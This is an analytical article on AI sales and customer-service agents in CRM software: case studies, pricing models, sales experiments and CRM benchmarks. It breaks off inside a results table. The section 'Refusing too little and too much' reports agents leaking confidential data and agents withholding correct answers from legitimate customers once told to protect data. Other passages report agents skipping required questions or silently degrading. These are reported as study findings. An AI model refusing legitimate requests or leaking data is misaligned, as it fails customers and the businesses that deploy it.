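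Fixed code can easily handle a click on an unsubscribe link, but people also opt out in their own words, as in "please take us off your list, and tell your colleague who phoned". AgentSDR, an open-source tool described in *AgentSDR for multi-channel sales outreach* (Foroudian, 2026), blocks further emails to people who have unsubscribed and sorts replies into groups such as "Interested" and "Not Interested". If an agent files a request to stop under "Not Interested", it may end one campaign but leave the person on the list for the next, which can be illegal. AgentSDR also moves a deal forward by itself when its confidence is high, but asks a person before moving one back. This guards against excessive pessimism, although sales forecasts are more often too optimistic.

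### Four questions at Siemens

Siemens, the German industrial group, receives up to 3,000 inbound leads a week, which it has to distribute among seven business units and thousands of partners. Salesforce's *From Reactive to Proactive* describes two agents that Salesforce engineers built for this work. One sends the first email, reminds people who don't answer and handles opt-outs. When a lead clicks a link in the email, a chat opens with the other agent, which asks the qualifying questions. Salesforce chose chat because clearing up vague answers by email is slow. If a lead wants new equipment "soon", the chat agent can immediately ask whether that means next week or next quarter.

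The questions follow a traditional sales checklist called BANT (budget, authority, need and timeline). The agent needs to find out whether the company has money for the purchase, whether the contact can approve it, whether the product solves a problem they have, and when they want to buy.

In the first version, the model chose the next step based on its prompt and the conversation. This worked well enough for some users, but the agent occasionally skipped a question and left a gap in the CRM. Salesforce publishes no transcripts, but if a lead wrote "we're opening a plant in March and need 40 valves", the model might send a friendly closing message because the lead sounded well informed and ready to buy, even though nobody had mentioned the budget. The agent also struggled to return to its questions after a lead changed the subject.

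The engineers then rebuilt the agent in Agent Script, so fixed logic sets the order of the questions and the agent moves on only at an explicit command. If a lead asks about something else, the agent answers briefly and repeats the unanswered question. Optional questions come later, because a long list at the start frustrated people. The model still has to judge whether an answer such as "We could probably find the money if the plant manager likes it" counts as positive.

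After the conversation, the lead has 24 hours to return and change an answer, perhaps after talking to the finance department. The software then counts the positive answers. A lead with at least two qualifies, and the assignment rules send it to a salesperson. The CRM records a lead with fewer than two as not qualified at that stage.

Four answers, each positive or not, can combine in 16 ways, and 11 of these pass the threshold. A manager with a budget and the authority to spend it passes even without needing the product. An engineer with an urgent need fails if she doesn't know the budget, can't sign the order and has no date yet, although she may be the person who persuades her boss to buy. The 24-hour window may also lose sales. As Salesforce describes it, even a lead with four positive answers waits until the window ends, yet Salesforce's own sales development director says the first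 company to reach a prospect usually wins the deal.

In a second account, Salesforce reports that response times at Siemens fell from days to minutes and that 2,500 leads a month get a first response. It is hard to tell what share of leads the agents handle, because the 2,500 counts only leads that are "in scope", and the figure of 3,000 leads a week, or about 13,000 a month, is a maximum. Siemens may well be selling more, but neither account gives conversion figures, so they don't show whether faster replies increased sales.

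### Thirty leads that nobody calls

This example uses invented error rates to show the harm a qualification agent can do. Suppose 3,000 leads arrive in a week and 300 of them are good, meaning a salesperson should talk to them. The agent correctly judges 90 percent of the good leads and 90 percent of the bad ones.

| | Agent passes on | Agent rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good leads | 270 | 30 | 300 |
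| Bad leads | 270 | 2,430 | 2,700 |
| Total | 540 | 2,460 | 3,000 |

Half of the leads that reach the sales team are bad, even though the agent is right 90 percent of the time. Of the 3,000 leads, 2,700 are bad and 300 are good. The agent correctly passes on 270 of the good leads, but it also passes on 270 of the bad ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because an agent that rejected every lead would also be right 90 percent of the time.

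Salespeople usually discover the 270 bad leads within one phone call, and they complain. The 30 good leads that the agent rejected go unnoticed because no salesperson calls them. They buy from a competitor or not at all, and the CRM shows each one as a rejected lead that never became a customer, just as it would for a correct rejection. If the company later uses its sales results to improve the agent, it may count those 30 as correct rejections.

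The invisible mistake can easily be the more expensive one. Suppose that one good lead in five places an order, and that each order is worth $6,000, like Bosu's. The 30 rejected leads would have brought in $36,000 that week. The 270 bad ones, at 20 minutes each, take up 90 hours of salespeople's time, which at $60 an hour costs $5,400. This company should make its agent less strict. But its managers hear complaints only about the bad leads, so they will be tempted to do the opposite. (For a company that sells $50 products, they might be right.)

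To find the missing leads, the company has to pick some of the rejected ones at random and have salespeople treat them as if they had qualified. The sample needs to be fairly large because only 1.2 percent of the rejected leads are good. A sample of 100 has a 29 percent chance of containing no good leads. A sample of 300 will contain about four on average, and has only about a 2 percent chance of containing none. If Delaney instead picks the rejected leads that look promising, she may gain a few sales, but she can't estimate how many good leads remain among the rest.

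### What Salesforce counts

Salesforce has published more numbers about its own sales agent than most companies have about theirs, though it keeps changing what it counts. It started using the agent in July 2025 to follow up leads that its employees had ignored. CIO Upside reports $500,000 of pipeline from 8,000 such leads in three weeks. In its review of Agentforce's first year, Salesforce reports $1.7 million of pipeline from 43,000 leads. Pipeline is the estimated value of open sales opportunities, many of which never become revenue.

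The most complete figures run to October 1, 2025. By then, the agent had worked on 68,000 leads, sent 156,000 emails, received 2,400 replies and booked 800 meetings, and "dozens" of deals had closed. That comes to 195 emails for each meeting and about 12 meetings for every 1,000 leads. Salespeople are unlikely to accept such a low rate of success, which is the best argument for giving the job to software. Every email included a statement that it came from an AI agent, so the people who replied had a chance to know that.

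The later totals are much larger. In March 2026, a Salesforce executive said agents had contacted 130,000 leads and created 3,200 opportunities in four months (Wilkinson, 2026, *Salesforce Agentforce Sales Brings 'Agentic Selling' Into The CX Spotlight*). In April, Mhatre reported a pipeline of more than $100 million, over 10,000 opportunities and 1,500 closed deals to which agents had contributed. The closed deals are real sales, but Mhatre gives no revenue for them, and "contributed" could mean anything from finding the customer to sending one reminder. The increase from $1.7 million is partly due to a wider count, since the earlier figure covered only dormant leads.

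Even without the agent, Salesforce would have made some sales to dormant leads, because they used to receive bulk emails and some would have come back by themselves. Salesforce could measure the agent's effect by sending a random tenth of these leads the old emails instead and comparing the two groups' sales after six months. With millions of leads, this test would cost the company very little.

Selection also makes it hard to compare agents with employees. Salesforce reports that the agent's emails get more engagement than those its employees write, but it gives no figures, and the two write to different leads. SaaStr's *PayPal Put Agentforce on 8,000 Leads a Month* reports that PayPal's agent turns leads into meetings at a rate about 50 percent higher than employees did alone. The agent sends up to ten reminders to each merchant who signed up but dropped out along the way. PayPal's staff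 had never had time for these merchants, so the employees' rate presumably comes from other leads. The merchants had also already chosen PayPal once. The result shows that the agent can book many meetings for salespeople, but a meeting is still several steps away from revenue.

### Ten people to one at Vercel

Vercel's agent took over work from the ten employees who handled the company's inbound leads. After the agent launched in August 2025, one person did the job in the United States, and another spent about a fifth of their time on Europe and Asia.

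For the first six weeks, the agent only made suggestions. Vercel's best sales development representative reviewed every one and sent corrections to the engineer until she had no more to make. Because she saw every suggestion, she could also notice good leads that the agent suggested rejecting. This is the most thorough check in any of these accounts, but unless she called a rejected lead, she could judge it only from what the agent had found.

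Tunguz (2025) reports in *Vercel's AI Sales Agent* that responses became faster while the share of leads that became opportunities stayed flat. That share doesn't measure revenue, and the comparison is between different months, during which Vercel's products, prices and visitors may have changed. Still, the leads came through the same channel before and after, which makes this a better comparison than PayPal's. The flat rate suggests that the agent is about as good as the average of the ten salespeople it replaced, which is impressive for software that costs about $5,000 a year to run, plus a fifth of an engineer's time. SaaStr writes that the agent performs like a salesperson in the 90th percentile, but if it did, conversion should have gone up when it replaced a team of mixed ability.

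Vercel moved nine people to other work, mostly contacting new prospects, though some reports said it had fired them. SaaStr repeats the company's estimate of a 32-fold return, which counts ten salaries as saved, but Vercel still pays those employees. It gained their time, and the value of that time depends on what they sell in their new jobs. SaaStr adds that the sales development team's quotas rose by 30 percent that quarter, but this doesn't show that the team met them.

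The work left for people is mostly checking. Vercel warns that an agent can slowly stop doing its job without anyone noticing until a number changes, and recommends that someone review its output for an hour or two a day.

### Experiments with a comparison group

Microsoft came closer to a proper test in a pilot with its small-business customers. Its agent turned leads into opportunities at a rate 8 percentage points higher than salespeople did, which "effectively" doubled the yield, so the rates must have been about 8 percent for salespeople and about 16 percent for the agent. According to JStrauss, both groups worked from the same pools of leads, over the same period and with the same follow-up. But JStrauss does not say that Microsoft assigned customers at random, so the salespeople and the agent may have contacted different kinds of customers. A higher rate also might not mean more sales,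 because salespeople who have to work on every opportunity they open have a reason to be choosy, and an agent may open them more freely.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a large online shopping platform. In September and October 2023, the platform randomly gave a chatbot to two thirds of about 44,600 shoppers who had asked a question before buying. The others got an automatic message telling them that no customer service was available. Sales were 16.3 percent higher in the chatbot group, mainly because more people bought something. The average shopper across both groups spent $1.86, so the gain was roughly 27 cents per person. Fang and colleagues found no sign that returns or customer ratings got worse.

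This is good evidence that answering a shopper's question sells more than ignoring it. It can't show whether the chatbot sells as well as a person, because the comparison group had nobody to talk to. The researchers had no access to the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot informed people or talked them into buying. One of the five researchers worked for the platform, and two others were its consultants. The average purchase was about $27, and a shopper choosing a phone case behaves quite differently from a Siemens customer who needs three colleagues to sign off on a purchase.

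*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a much larger experiment with newer models, covering 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites from May to September 2026. Some visitors saw no agent. Others saw either Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same tools and appearance as Javo. On 20 of the sites, another group could chat with the site's own employees.

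Compared with no agent, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.1 to 14.9. This figure includes visitors who never opened the chat and subtracts refunds and cancellations. Javo did about as well as employees. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26 percent went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with a person. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with an employee. Tannenbaum gives the permitted shortfall against employees as 10 percent in the plan and 7 percent in the results, but Javo meets both limits because the confidence interval only goes down to 5 percent below the employees. However, the human and AI chat windows looked different from the start, so they may have attracted different people.

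A stronger reason for caution is that Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that sells Javo. He also recruited many of the sites through his own clients and contacts, and reports no independent statistical review. Oddly, his results imply that a site with the GPT-5.2 agent would have earned about 6 percent less per visitor than a site with no agent. Javo earned 10.0 percent more per visitor than no agent and 16.9 percent more than the GPT-5.2 agent, and 1.100 divided by 1.169 is 0.94. The GPT-5.2 agent may have put buyers off, or the gap may be mostly noise, since the confidence intervals are wide enough to allow that. Tannenbaum doesn't discuss the gap. Until someone outside the company repeats the experiment, the comparison with no agent deserves moderate confidence, and the comparison with the GPT-5.2 agent deserves rather less.

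Only 15 of the 100 sites sold services such as freight, repairs or language courses, where the result is typically a lead, an enrollment or a booked consultation. The revenue figure excludes these sites. So neither experiment tests the job that Siemens and Vercel gave their agents, deciding which business customers a salesperson should call.

HubSpot's claim is closer to that job, but it has no control group. *We doubled our outbound conversion rate with automated prospecting* attributes the doubling to an agent that watches for relevant news about a company and drafts an email when it finds some. HubSpot previously ran one campaign a month, which reached only 10 to 20 percent of each salesperson's cold contacts. The agent changed both the timing and the writing of the emails, and better timing alone might explain the improvement.

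Even a perfect experiment inside one company would miss what happens when its competitors use agents too. *Dear Sir or Madam, please ignore the nine emails* (Gupta, 2026) reports a survey in which 77 percent of sellers and sales leaders said that AI had improved their prospecting results. Yet a first meeting now takes six to ten attempts, up from one to five in 2018. Many other things have changed since 2018, so AI may not be the cause. But both findings would make sense if each agent helps its owner get ahead of other sellers while the agents together fill buyers' inboxes. Fang and colleagues suggest that competition could similarly cancel out some of online shops' gains from chatbots once every shop has one.

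## How enterprise software changes

An agent works through tool calls, so it doesn't need the screens that a vendor built for employees. Once a vendor opens its tools to outside software, employees can also skip the screens by telling ChatGPT or Claude what they want done. They then open the CRM less often, which is a problem for vendors that charge per user.

### Access without screens

Business software has long had application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. But every API has its own commands, so programmers had to write a separate connector for each pair of systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the exchange. The owner of a system runs an MCP server, which provides the system's tools to any connected AI application in the same format. Connecting five AI applications to 20 business systems would take 100 separate connectors.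 With a shared protocol, programmers add support for it 25 times, once for each application and each system.

Salesforce sells this kind of access as Headless 360 ("headless" software runs without a screen). Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that helps companies negotiate with Salesforce, says Salesforce announced it on April 15, 2026, and that it includes more than 60 MCP tools. Agents can also use ordinary APIs or typed commands.

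Salesforce offers AIforce for people who still want a visual interface. Kelly (2026), in *Salesforce wants enterprises to ‘break free of a shared user interface’*, reports that users describe the screen they need and the software builds it. A sales manager could ask for a list of deals that haven't moved in three weeks and get it inside Claude. Fixed screens had the advantage of showing everyone the same thing. If two managers describe "deals at risk" differently, they may get different lists and argue about the numbers before they notice that their descriptions differ.

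The partnerships with the AI companies build on these connections. Claudeforce, announced with Anthropic on August 26, includes a plugin with 37 ready-made sales skills, such as preparing for a meeting or reviewing the pipeline. Salesforce says an administrator connects it once for the whole sales team. ChatGPTforce, announced with OpenAI on December 2, adds voice control and can build a quote and send it for approval.

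### A deal updated from the car

Suppose Aparna Bosu is considering a second order from Cloud Kicks, and at a meeting she raises it from 50 pairs of sneakers to 80. On the way back, her account executive tells ChatGPT to change the order to 80 pairs, move the deal to the negotiation stage and expect it to close on the 18th. The request might reach the record like this:

1. ChatGPT turns the speech into text and gives it to the model, along with the tool descriptions from Salesforce's MCP server.
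2. The model calls a search tool. The request runs under the account executive's Salesforce account, so it finds only deals that this person may see.
3. The search returns one deal under Get Cloudy West and another under Get Cloudy Consulting. The model chooses one or asks which is right.
4. The model writes a second tool call with the deal's ID, the new stage, the date and the new value of $9,600.
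5. Salesforce checks whether this account may edit the deal and then applies Cloud Kicks' own rules. One rule might reject the negotiation stage if the deal has no quote, and another might send a large discount to a manager for approval.
6. If the change passes, Salesforce saves it and runs any automation that a change of stage normally starts. The forecast changes as well.
7. Salesforce returns the result as text, and ChatGPT tells the account executive.

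The language model interprets the account executive's request, and Salesforce checks whether the change is allowed. Salesforce promises that existing permissions and approvals apply in ChatGPT, and it routes actions from Claude through its own platform "to help ensure business rules are always enforced". Some rules can still be missed, because some companies have made a field compulsory only in a screen's layout, and Salesforce doesn't apply that requirement to requests made through an API. A company that opens its CRM to outside agents should therefore move such requirements into the database's own rules.

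Even well-placed rules can't check a record against what the user said. If ChatGPT interprets a spoken "80 pairs" as "18 pairs", Salesforce will save 18. Permissions also depend on which account makes the request. If a company connects its own agent through a shared account, every user of that agent gets the shared account's access, which may be far too broad.

### What vendors charge for

Vendors have traditionally sold CRM software by the seat, meaning a license for one employee. Salesforce still does, and its *AI App Development Pricing* lists a basic platform license at $25 per user a month and a fuller one at $100. Seat pricing is poorly suited to agents, because a vendor whose agent replaced nine of a customer's ten employees could lose nine seats.

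Salesforce first charged $2 per conversation for Agentforce. In May 2025, it added Flex Credits, which cost $500 per 100,000 (Salesforce, 2025). A standard action, such as updating a record, uses 20 credits, or 10 cents. Salesforce justified the change by arguing that a flat price per conversation doesn't reflect how much work the agent does.

Customers can now choose among several pricing units. The prices below come from Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) and Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent*.

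| Unit | List price | What raises the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | $125 a month for unmetered use by that employee (Salesforce) | Hiring |
| Conversation | $2 (Salesforce) | More enquiries |
| Action | $0.10, or $0.15 by voice (Salesforce) | More steps, including repeated ones |
| Resolved case | $2 (Salesforce), $0.99 (Fin) | More cases that count as resolved |
| Lead | $2 per lead worked (Salesforce); $9.99 if qualified, $0.99 if disqualified (Fin) | More leads and, with Fin, more that qualify |

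For employees who use agents lightly, paying per action is much cheaper than the $125 monthly license. In one of Salesforce's examples, 100 employees each handle three cases a day with three agent actions per case, which costs $18 per employee a month. The license is cheaper only for employees who trigger more than 1,250 actions a month, though it also includes other AI features.

Credits are harder to budget for, as Constellation Research warned in *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* when they came out. Salesforce itself seems to have made a mistake in an example about phone reservations. It gives the cost of a call with four voice actions as $0.15, but that is the price of one action. The call costs $0.60, which is consistent with the monthly total in the same example.

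Fin has an incentive to accept doubtful leads, because it earns ten times as much when its agent accepts a lead as when it rejects one. The customer sets the criteria, but Fin's agent decides whether a lead who says "maybe next year" meets them. Salesforce charges $2 per lead either way, so it has no such incentive. At that price, the 68,000 leads that Salesforce's own agent had worked on by October 2025 would have cost an outside customer $136,000, or $170 for each of the 800 meetings they led to.

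### A bill for 1,000 late deliveries

Suppose 1,000 Cloud Kicks customers a month write about late deliveries. The agent solves 600 of the problems quickly and 300 after a longer conversation. The other 100 customers eventually ask for a person.

| Result | Requests | Actions per request | Total actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved quickly | 600 | 3 | 1,800 |
| Solved after a long conversation | 300 | 8 | 2,400 |
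| Passed to an employee | 100 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 5,400 |

Cloud Kicks pays $540 at 10 cents per action, or $2,000 at $2 per conversation. Salesforce's Help Agent, which charges $2 per resolution, costs $1,800 for the 900 solved cases, and Fin costs $891. These figures leave out other fees, such as seats for the employees who take over the remaining 100 cases.

Suppose the developer forgets to remove a tool from the agent's list after use, so the model keeps looking up the same order and the number of actions doubles. The total bill under per-action pricing rises to $1,080, while the other three bills stay the same. Salesforce charges for each repeated action, such as a second search for appointment times in its example of scheduling a repair. With 900 of 1,000 cases solved, paying per action costs more than Fin once the average conversation exceeds about nine actions, and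 more than paying per conversation once it exceeds 20.

Failures are also expensive under per-action pricing. The 100 unsolved requests are 10 percent of all requests but 22 percent of the bill, because the agent took more actions on them before it stopped. Cloud Kicks pays $120 for these attempts and then pays an employee to solve the problems. Under either per-resolution price, it pays the vendor nothing for unsolved requests. CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing* reports that Salesforce waives the charge when a customer asks for a person or leaves unsatisfied. Fin charges at most once per conversation, however many questions the customer asks.

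When buyers pay by result, they and the vendor can disagree about what counts as one. According to its pricing page, Fin counts a case as resolved if the customer requests no further help after the agent's last answer, so the case counts even if Bosu gives up and phones the courier. Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* describes a stricter standard, under which only problems "confirmed solved" count. If 90 of the 900 customers had given up, Cloud Kicks would be paying $1.10 for each problem that Fin solved. A buyer can check by calling a random sample of the customers who went silent and asking whether their problem was solved.

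Testing also costs money. Salesforce charges 16 credits per action in a test environment instead of 20, so testing all 1,000 conversations would cost $432. Sending sneakers to the wrong town would cost far more, but a manager watching the credit balance may be tempted to test less. Salesforce offers a tool that tracks credits almost in real time and sends alerts.

### Who gets the money

If Bosu's account executive never opens Salesforce, Cloud Kicks may start to wonder what it is paying Salesforce for.

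Vellante and Gilbert's *Salesforce after Dreamforce* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes how an agent can now generate an interface around a task inside Claude or Slack, so the employee starts with a desired outcome instead of the CRM's screen. It warns that when the interface moves elsewhere, the customer's next purchase may not stay with Salesforce. Whoever owns the interface can see which tasks people ask for and offer to do the next one. An assistant connected to a salesperson's email, calendar and CRM may come to have more information about a deal than the CRM does. OpenAI also gets more than usage from its partnership with Salesforce, because marketers can now use Salesforce to send it data on their customers' purchases to improve the targeting of ads in ChatGPT.

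In the CRM vendors' favor, Salesforce still checked the update from the car and stored it as a Salesforce record. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, notes that the company has similar connections to Microsoft's Copilot. A customer can therefore switch assistants without moving any records, whereas replacing the CRM means moving years of data and rebuilding the rules around it. There is some evidence that customers expect to keep paying. SiliconANGLE cites interviews by the research firm Qualitate in which 75 percent of customers who had modeled or experienced the cost of headless access expected to spend more on Salesforce. But most of the organizations interviewed were still running pilots of Agentforce, and higher spending would not show that they were getting more value from the software.

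Salesforce also sets the terms of access for outside agents. According to Redress Compliance, basic MCP access comes with Enterprise Edition and higher, but every request must run under an account with a valid license. Agentforce actions that an outside agent calls through MCP use credits. Redress Compliance adds that requests can also count towards a company's API allowance. Despite these fees and quotas, a customer who pays can still let an outside agent in.

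The largest fee is still unknown. In June, Salesforce's price list for credits included two new charges for Headless 360, one for operations on records and one for running automated processes, both priced "TBA". The August list has a single charge for a "Headless Platform Interaction", also without a price. This charge will be added to existing ones, and Redress Compliance reports that Salesforce has promised 30 days' notice. Cloud Kicks can therefore build its sales process around ChatGPT today without knowing what updating a record will cost next year. Redress Compliance has a commercial interest in such concerns, but Salesforce's own document leaves the price blank. In May, Salesforce's executives presented Headless 360 to investors as a new source of revenue, according to *Salesforce’s Headless 360 monetization play could give CIOs a familiar budgeting headache* (2026).

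For the next few years, CRM vendors probably have the stronger position, because an assistant that can't reach the records is little use to a sales team. How long this lasts depends on how hard it is for customers to leave. If Salesforce charges too much for access, customers have a reason to copy their data into another database and let agents work there. Agents may also make leaving easier, since they can read every record and rule through Headless 360 and help rebuild them elsewhere.

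Salesforce is also buying companies rather than relying only on its database. It completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin on September 10 (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*). Fin has more than 30,000 customers and its own language models for customer service, which makes Salesforce a little less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic. Fin also works with other companies' support software, including HubSpot's, so Salesforce can collect 99 cents for a case even when the records are in a competitor's system. Salesforce has since agreed to buy Braze, which makes marketing software, for about $5.6 billion and Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion.

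CRM vendors and AI developers need each other for now. Claude is the default model in Slack, which Salesforce owns, and Anthropic uses Salesforce as its CRM. Much of their competition is over how to split what customers pay for the same piece of work.

### Salesforce's revenue and its support staff

Salesforce reported that Agentforce's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) had reached $1.2 billion by the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended in April 2026. That was 205 percent more than a year earlier. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, puts the figure for the next quarter above $1.5 billion, but also writes that it passed $1 billion only in August. This contradicts Salesforce's own number, so the $1.5 billion figure is uncertain. If it is right, Agentforce brings in about 3 percent of the roughly $46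 billion in revenue that Salesforce expects for the full year.

Salesforce gave no separate figure for Agentforce in its December results. Instead, it reported 7.2 billion completed tasks, compared with 4 billion on a restated measure for an earlier period. This count covers AI "agents and features", according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026), so it includes more than agents. Usage has clearly grown, but a count of tasks doesn't measure their value, and an agent that does the same task twice may raise the count.

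Salesforce's accounts are not much help either. The company now divides its revenue into two broad categories, and one of them, "Agentforce Apps", includes sales and service software that existed long before agents did (Salesforce, 2026). Meanwhile, it has removed "Agentforce" from the names of top products, and Sales Cloud has its old name back (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce drops 'Agentforce' from product names*).

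Salesforce's total quarterly revenue rose 13 percent to $11.6 billion, while net income fell 2.5 percent. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) attributes $470 million of the revenue to Informatica, a data management company Salesforce had bought. Without Informatica, growth would have been between 8 and 9 percent. Agents have not visibly accelerated Salesforce's growth or eliminated its customers' workforces. Marc Benioff, the chief executive, told analysts that seats were "durable".

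In a 2025 podcast interview, Benioff said he had reduced Salesforce's own support department from about 9,000 people to about 5,000 because agents meant he needed fewer. The company then gave a milder explanation, saying it had stopped filling many support jobs when people left and had moved hundreds of employees to other departments, such as sales. Hundreds of transfers can't account for 4,000 jobs, so most of the reduction must have come from departures, layoffs or both. Parulekar's later remark about confidence in language models concerned how the agents work, not the job cuts.

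CXM cites Salesforce's claim that its help site has handled 4.3 million enquiries and resolved 70 percent of them automatically. That makes it plausible that agents replaced much of the work, but nearly 1.3 million enquiries were not resolved automatically, and these were probably the harder ones. Judging the cut would require knowing how long the customers who made them now wait and how many come back with the same problem.

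### Happy sales leaders and unchanged profits

In *Agentic AI's impact on sales growth is getting real*, Knapp and Esteban report on an Oliver Wyman consultancy survey of 100 sales leaders whose companies already use agents. Of the leaders, 89 percent saw a positive effect on sales growth, 87 percent on salespeople's productivity and 61 percent on lead conversion. Almost nobody reported a negative effect. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey about AI in general, found that only 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not risen.

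Both surveys can be right. Oliver Wyman surveyed only companies that were using agents, which left out any that had tried them and stopped, so its results were likely to be favorable. It also asked for the impressions of the people who run sales, many of whom presumably chose the software. A manager can sincerely believe that agents increased sales when the increase came from a new product.

Even a real improvement in a sales team's results can also have little effect on a company's profit. Suppose Cloud Kicks has sales of $100 million a year and an operating profit of $10 million. Its agent works on web leads, which bring in $5 million, and raises those sales by 10 percent, or $500,000. Making and shipping the extra sneakers costs $300,000, and the agent, its setup and the employee who checks its work cost another $150,000. Profit rises by $50,000, or half of one percent. The finance department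 would struggle to distinguish that from the effect of a change in the price of rubber, and might report that AI had no effect on profit.

Oliver Wyman's results fit this explanation, because the sales leaders reported less effect on operating costs than on growth. If an agent saves each salesperson five hours a week, the company doesn't benefit financially until it employs fewer people or the salespeople use those hours to sell more. Many companies have not reached that point. In August, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* reported that customers were still unsure whether their data was ready for agents.

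McKinsey's 37 percent is the share of companies that report any effect at all, so it would stay the same even if the effect doubled at every one of them.

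## How often agents complete CRM tasks correctly

Salesforce's count of completed tasks doesn't show how many the agents got right. The best public evidence on correctness comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with known correct results. Salesforce's own researchers have written several for CRM work.

### Looking up answers

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, May 2025) tested nine language models as agents in two invented companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers. The companies' CRMs held about 29,000 and 55,000 synthetic records. About two thirds of the experienced CRM users who inspected the records rated them as realistic. The agents were given 19 kinds of task from sales, customer service and preparing quotes, such as choosing the right queue for a support case or spotting an invalid combination of products in a quote. They could search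 the database but not change it, so the benchmark tests whether an agent finds the right answer, not whether it can safely act on it.

In single exchanges, the agent got the whole request at once. In conversations, another language model played a user who revealed the details bit by bit, so the agent had to ask for them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.1 percent in single exchanges and 35.1 percent in conversations at the company selling to businesses. At the company selling to consumers, its score fell from 58.3 to 30.0 percent. The headline figures of about 58 and 35 percent combine the single-exchange score from the consumer company with the conversation score from the business one.

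Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of Gemini's failed attempts. In nine, the agent did not get all the information it needed, and in only one was the simulated user at fault. In single exchanges, Gemini scored 83 to 90 percent on tasks that followed a set workflow, but only about 35 percent on tasks that required reading emails, call transcripts or help articles.

### Refusing too little and too much

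The same benchmark includes requests that an agent should refuse. Some are for another customer's phone number or orders, and others are for internal figures or the company's secret criteria for qualifying leads. The requests are direct and don't try to trick the agent. With the standard instructions, no model refused more than 2.9 percent of them, and most refused almost none.

Huang and colleagues then added explicit instructions to decline requests for sensitive information. In single exchanges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.4 to 24.2 percent, but its score on ordinary customer questions fell from 38.8 to 33.1 percent. Across nine models and two settings, task success fell in 13 of 18 comparisons, sometimes by only a fraction of a point, rose in four and stayed the same in one.

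The likely reason is that answering and refusing depend on the same judgment. The agent should tell Aparna Bosu when order 1234 will arrive, but not a competitor who asks in the same words. An instruction to protect order details makes the model more hesitant with both, and unless it can reliably tell them apart, it will withhold answers from some customers who have a good reason to ask. Huang and colleagues don't break down the lost points, so there may be other causes too, such as a longer prompt distracting the model from its task.

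Suppose Cloud Kicks receives 1,000 requests a week, ten of them for confidential information, and its agent performs like Gemini. The new instructions would prevent two or three disclosures, fail to prevent seven or eight, and leave 56 more customers without a correct answer. They are a poor way to protect data, though they may still be worth using if a single disclosure does enough harm.

Not every model showed this trade-off. GPT-4o mini refused 62.9 percent of the confidential requests in single exchanges without any loss of task success, although its success rate was only 8.5 percent, which left little room for a drop. Llama 4 Maverick's task success rose, but it still refused almost no confidential requests. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their refusal rates are a weak guide to those of current models.

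### Agents that use the screen

In *SCUBA*, Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested agents that use Salesforce as an employee does, by clicking and typing. The agents could change records and settings. The researchers based the 300 tasks on interviews with Salesforce users. One task, creating a sales territory, takes a person 31 steps across eight pages.

The best agent working from screenshots alone completed 39 percent of the tasks. The best browser agent, which also received the page's text and numbered labels for everything it could click, completed 51.33 percent. It ran on GPT-5, took 19 minutes per task on average, and depended on software that Dai and colleagues had heavily adapted to read Salesforce's pages. Showing the agents how a person had done the same or a similar task helped some of them a lot, and one screenshot agent improved from 27 to 48 percent. An agent that works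 through tool calls doesn't have to find the right button, so a test of such agents can mainly measure whether they choose the right actions.

### Every check has to pass

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), published on October 22, presents such a test. It has 555 tasks in nine domains: retail, customer support, field service, IT service, payments, travel, onboarding, sales and marketing. Each task starts with a fresh copy of a simulated CRM, in which the agent can change records. A language model plays the customer and receives the agent's replies but not its tool calls. The conversation runs until this model ends it or the agent reaches the limit of 30 turns or 20 minutes.

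Each task has a "contract", a list of checks that draws on up to six kinds:

- The agent took the required actions.
- It filled in the right details, such as the account number.
- It did things in the required order.
- Its replies told the customer what they needed to know.
- The database ended up in the right state.
- The agent did nothing that the task prohibits.

Ordinary code performs all of these checks except the one on replies, which a second language model judges.

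In one payments task, a customer asks to move $1,000 from an account that holds $180. The agent should check the transfer, find that there isn't enough money and tell her. The customer then says she meant $50. The contract requires the agent to check again before transferring the $50, prohibits it from transferring $1,000, and specifies the final balances of both accounts to the cent.

Each check returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and the score for the task is their product:

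Y = ∏ c(τ, x), over every check c in D

D is the set of checks in the task's contract, τ is the record of the conversation and tool calls, and x is the final state of the database. If any check scores 0, the product is 0. An agent that skipped the second check and transferred the $50 would leave both balances correct but still fail the task. This rule fails agents that get the right result by luck, which is appropriate when real money is involved, but it can also fail an agent that finds a sensible route nobody anticipated.

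### What sixteen systems scored

Banerjee and colleagues tested sixteen systems, each with a different language model in the same surrounding software. In the first run, the systems passed between 64.32 and 83.60 percent of the tasks. The table shows seven of the systems.

| Model | All tasks, first run | Customer support, first run | All tasks, mean of three runs | Tasks passed in all three runs | Model cost of first run |
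|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 63.2% | 85.5% | 78.2% | $16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7% | 65.6% | 83.3% | 73.5% | $191 |
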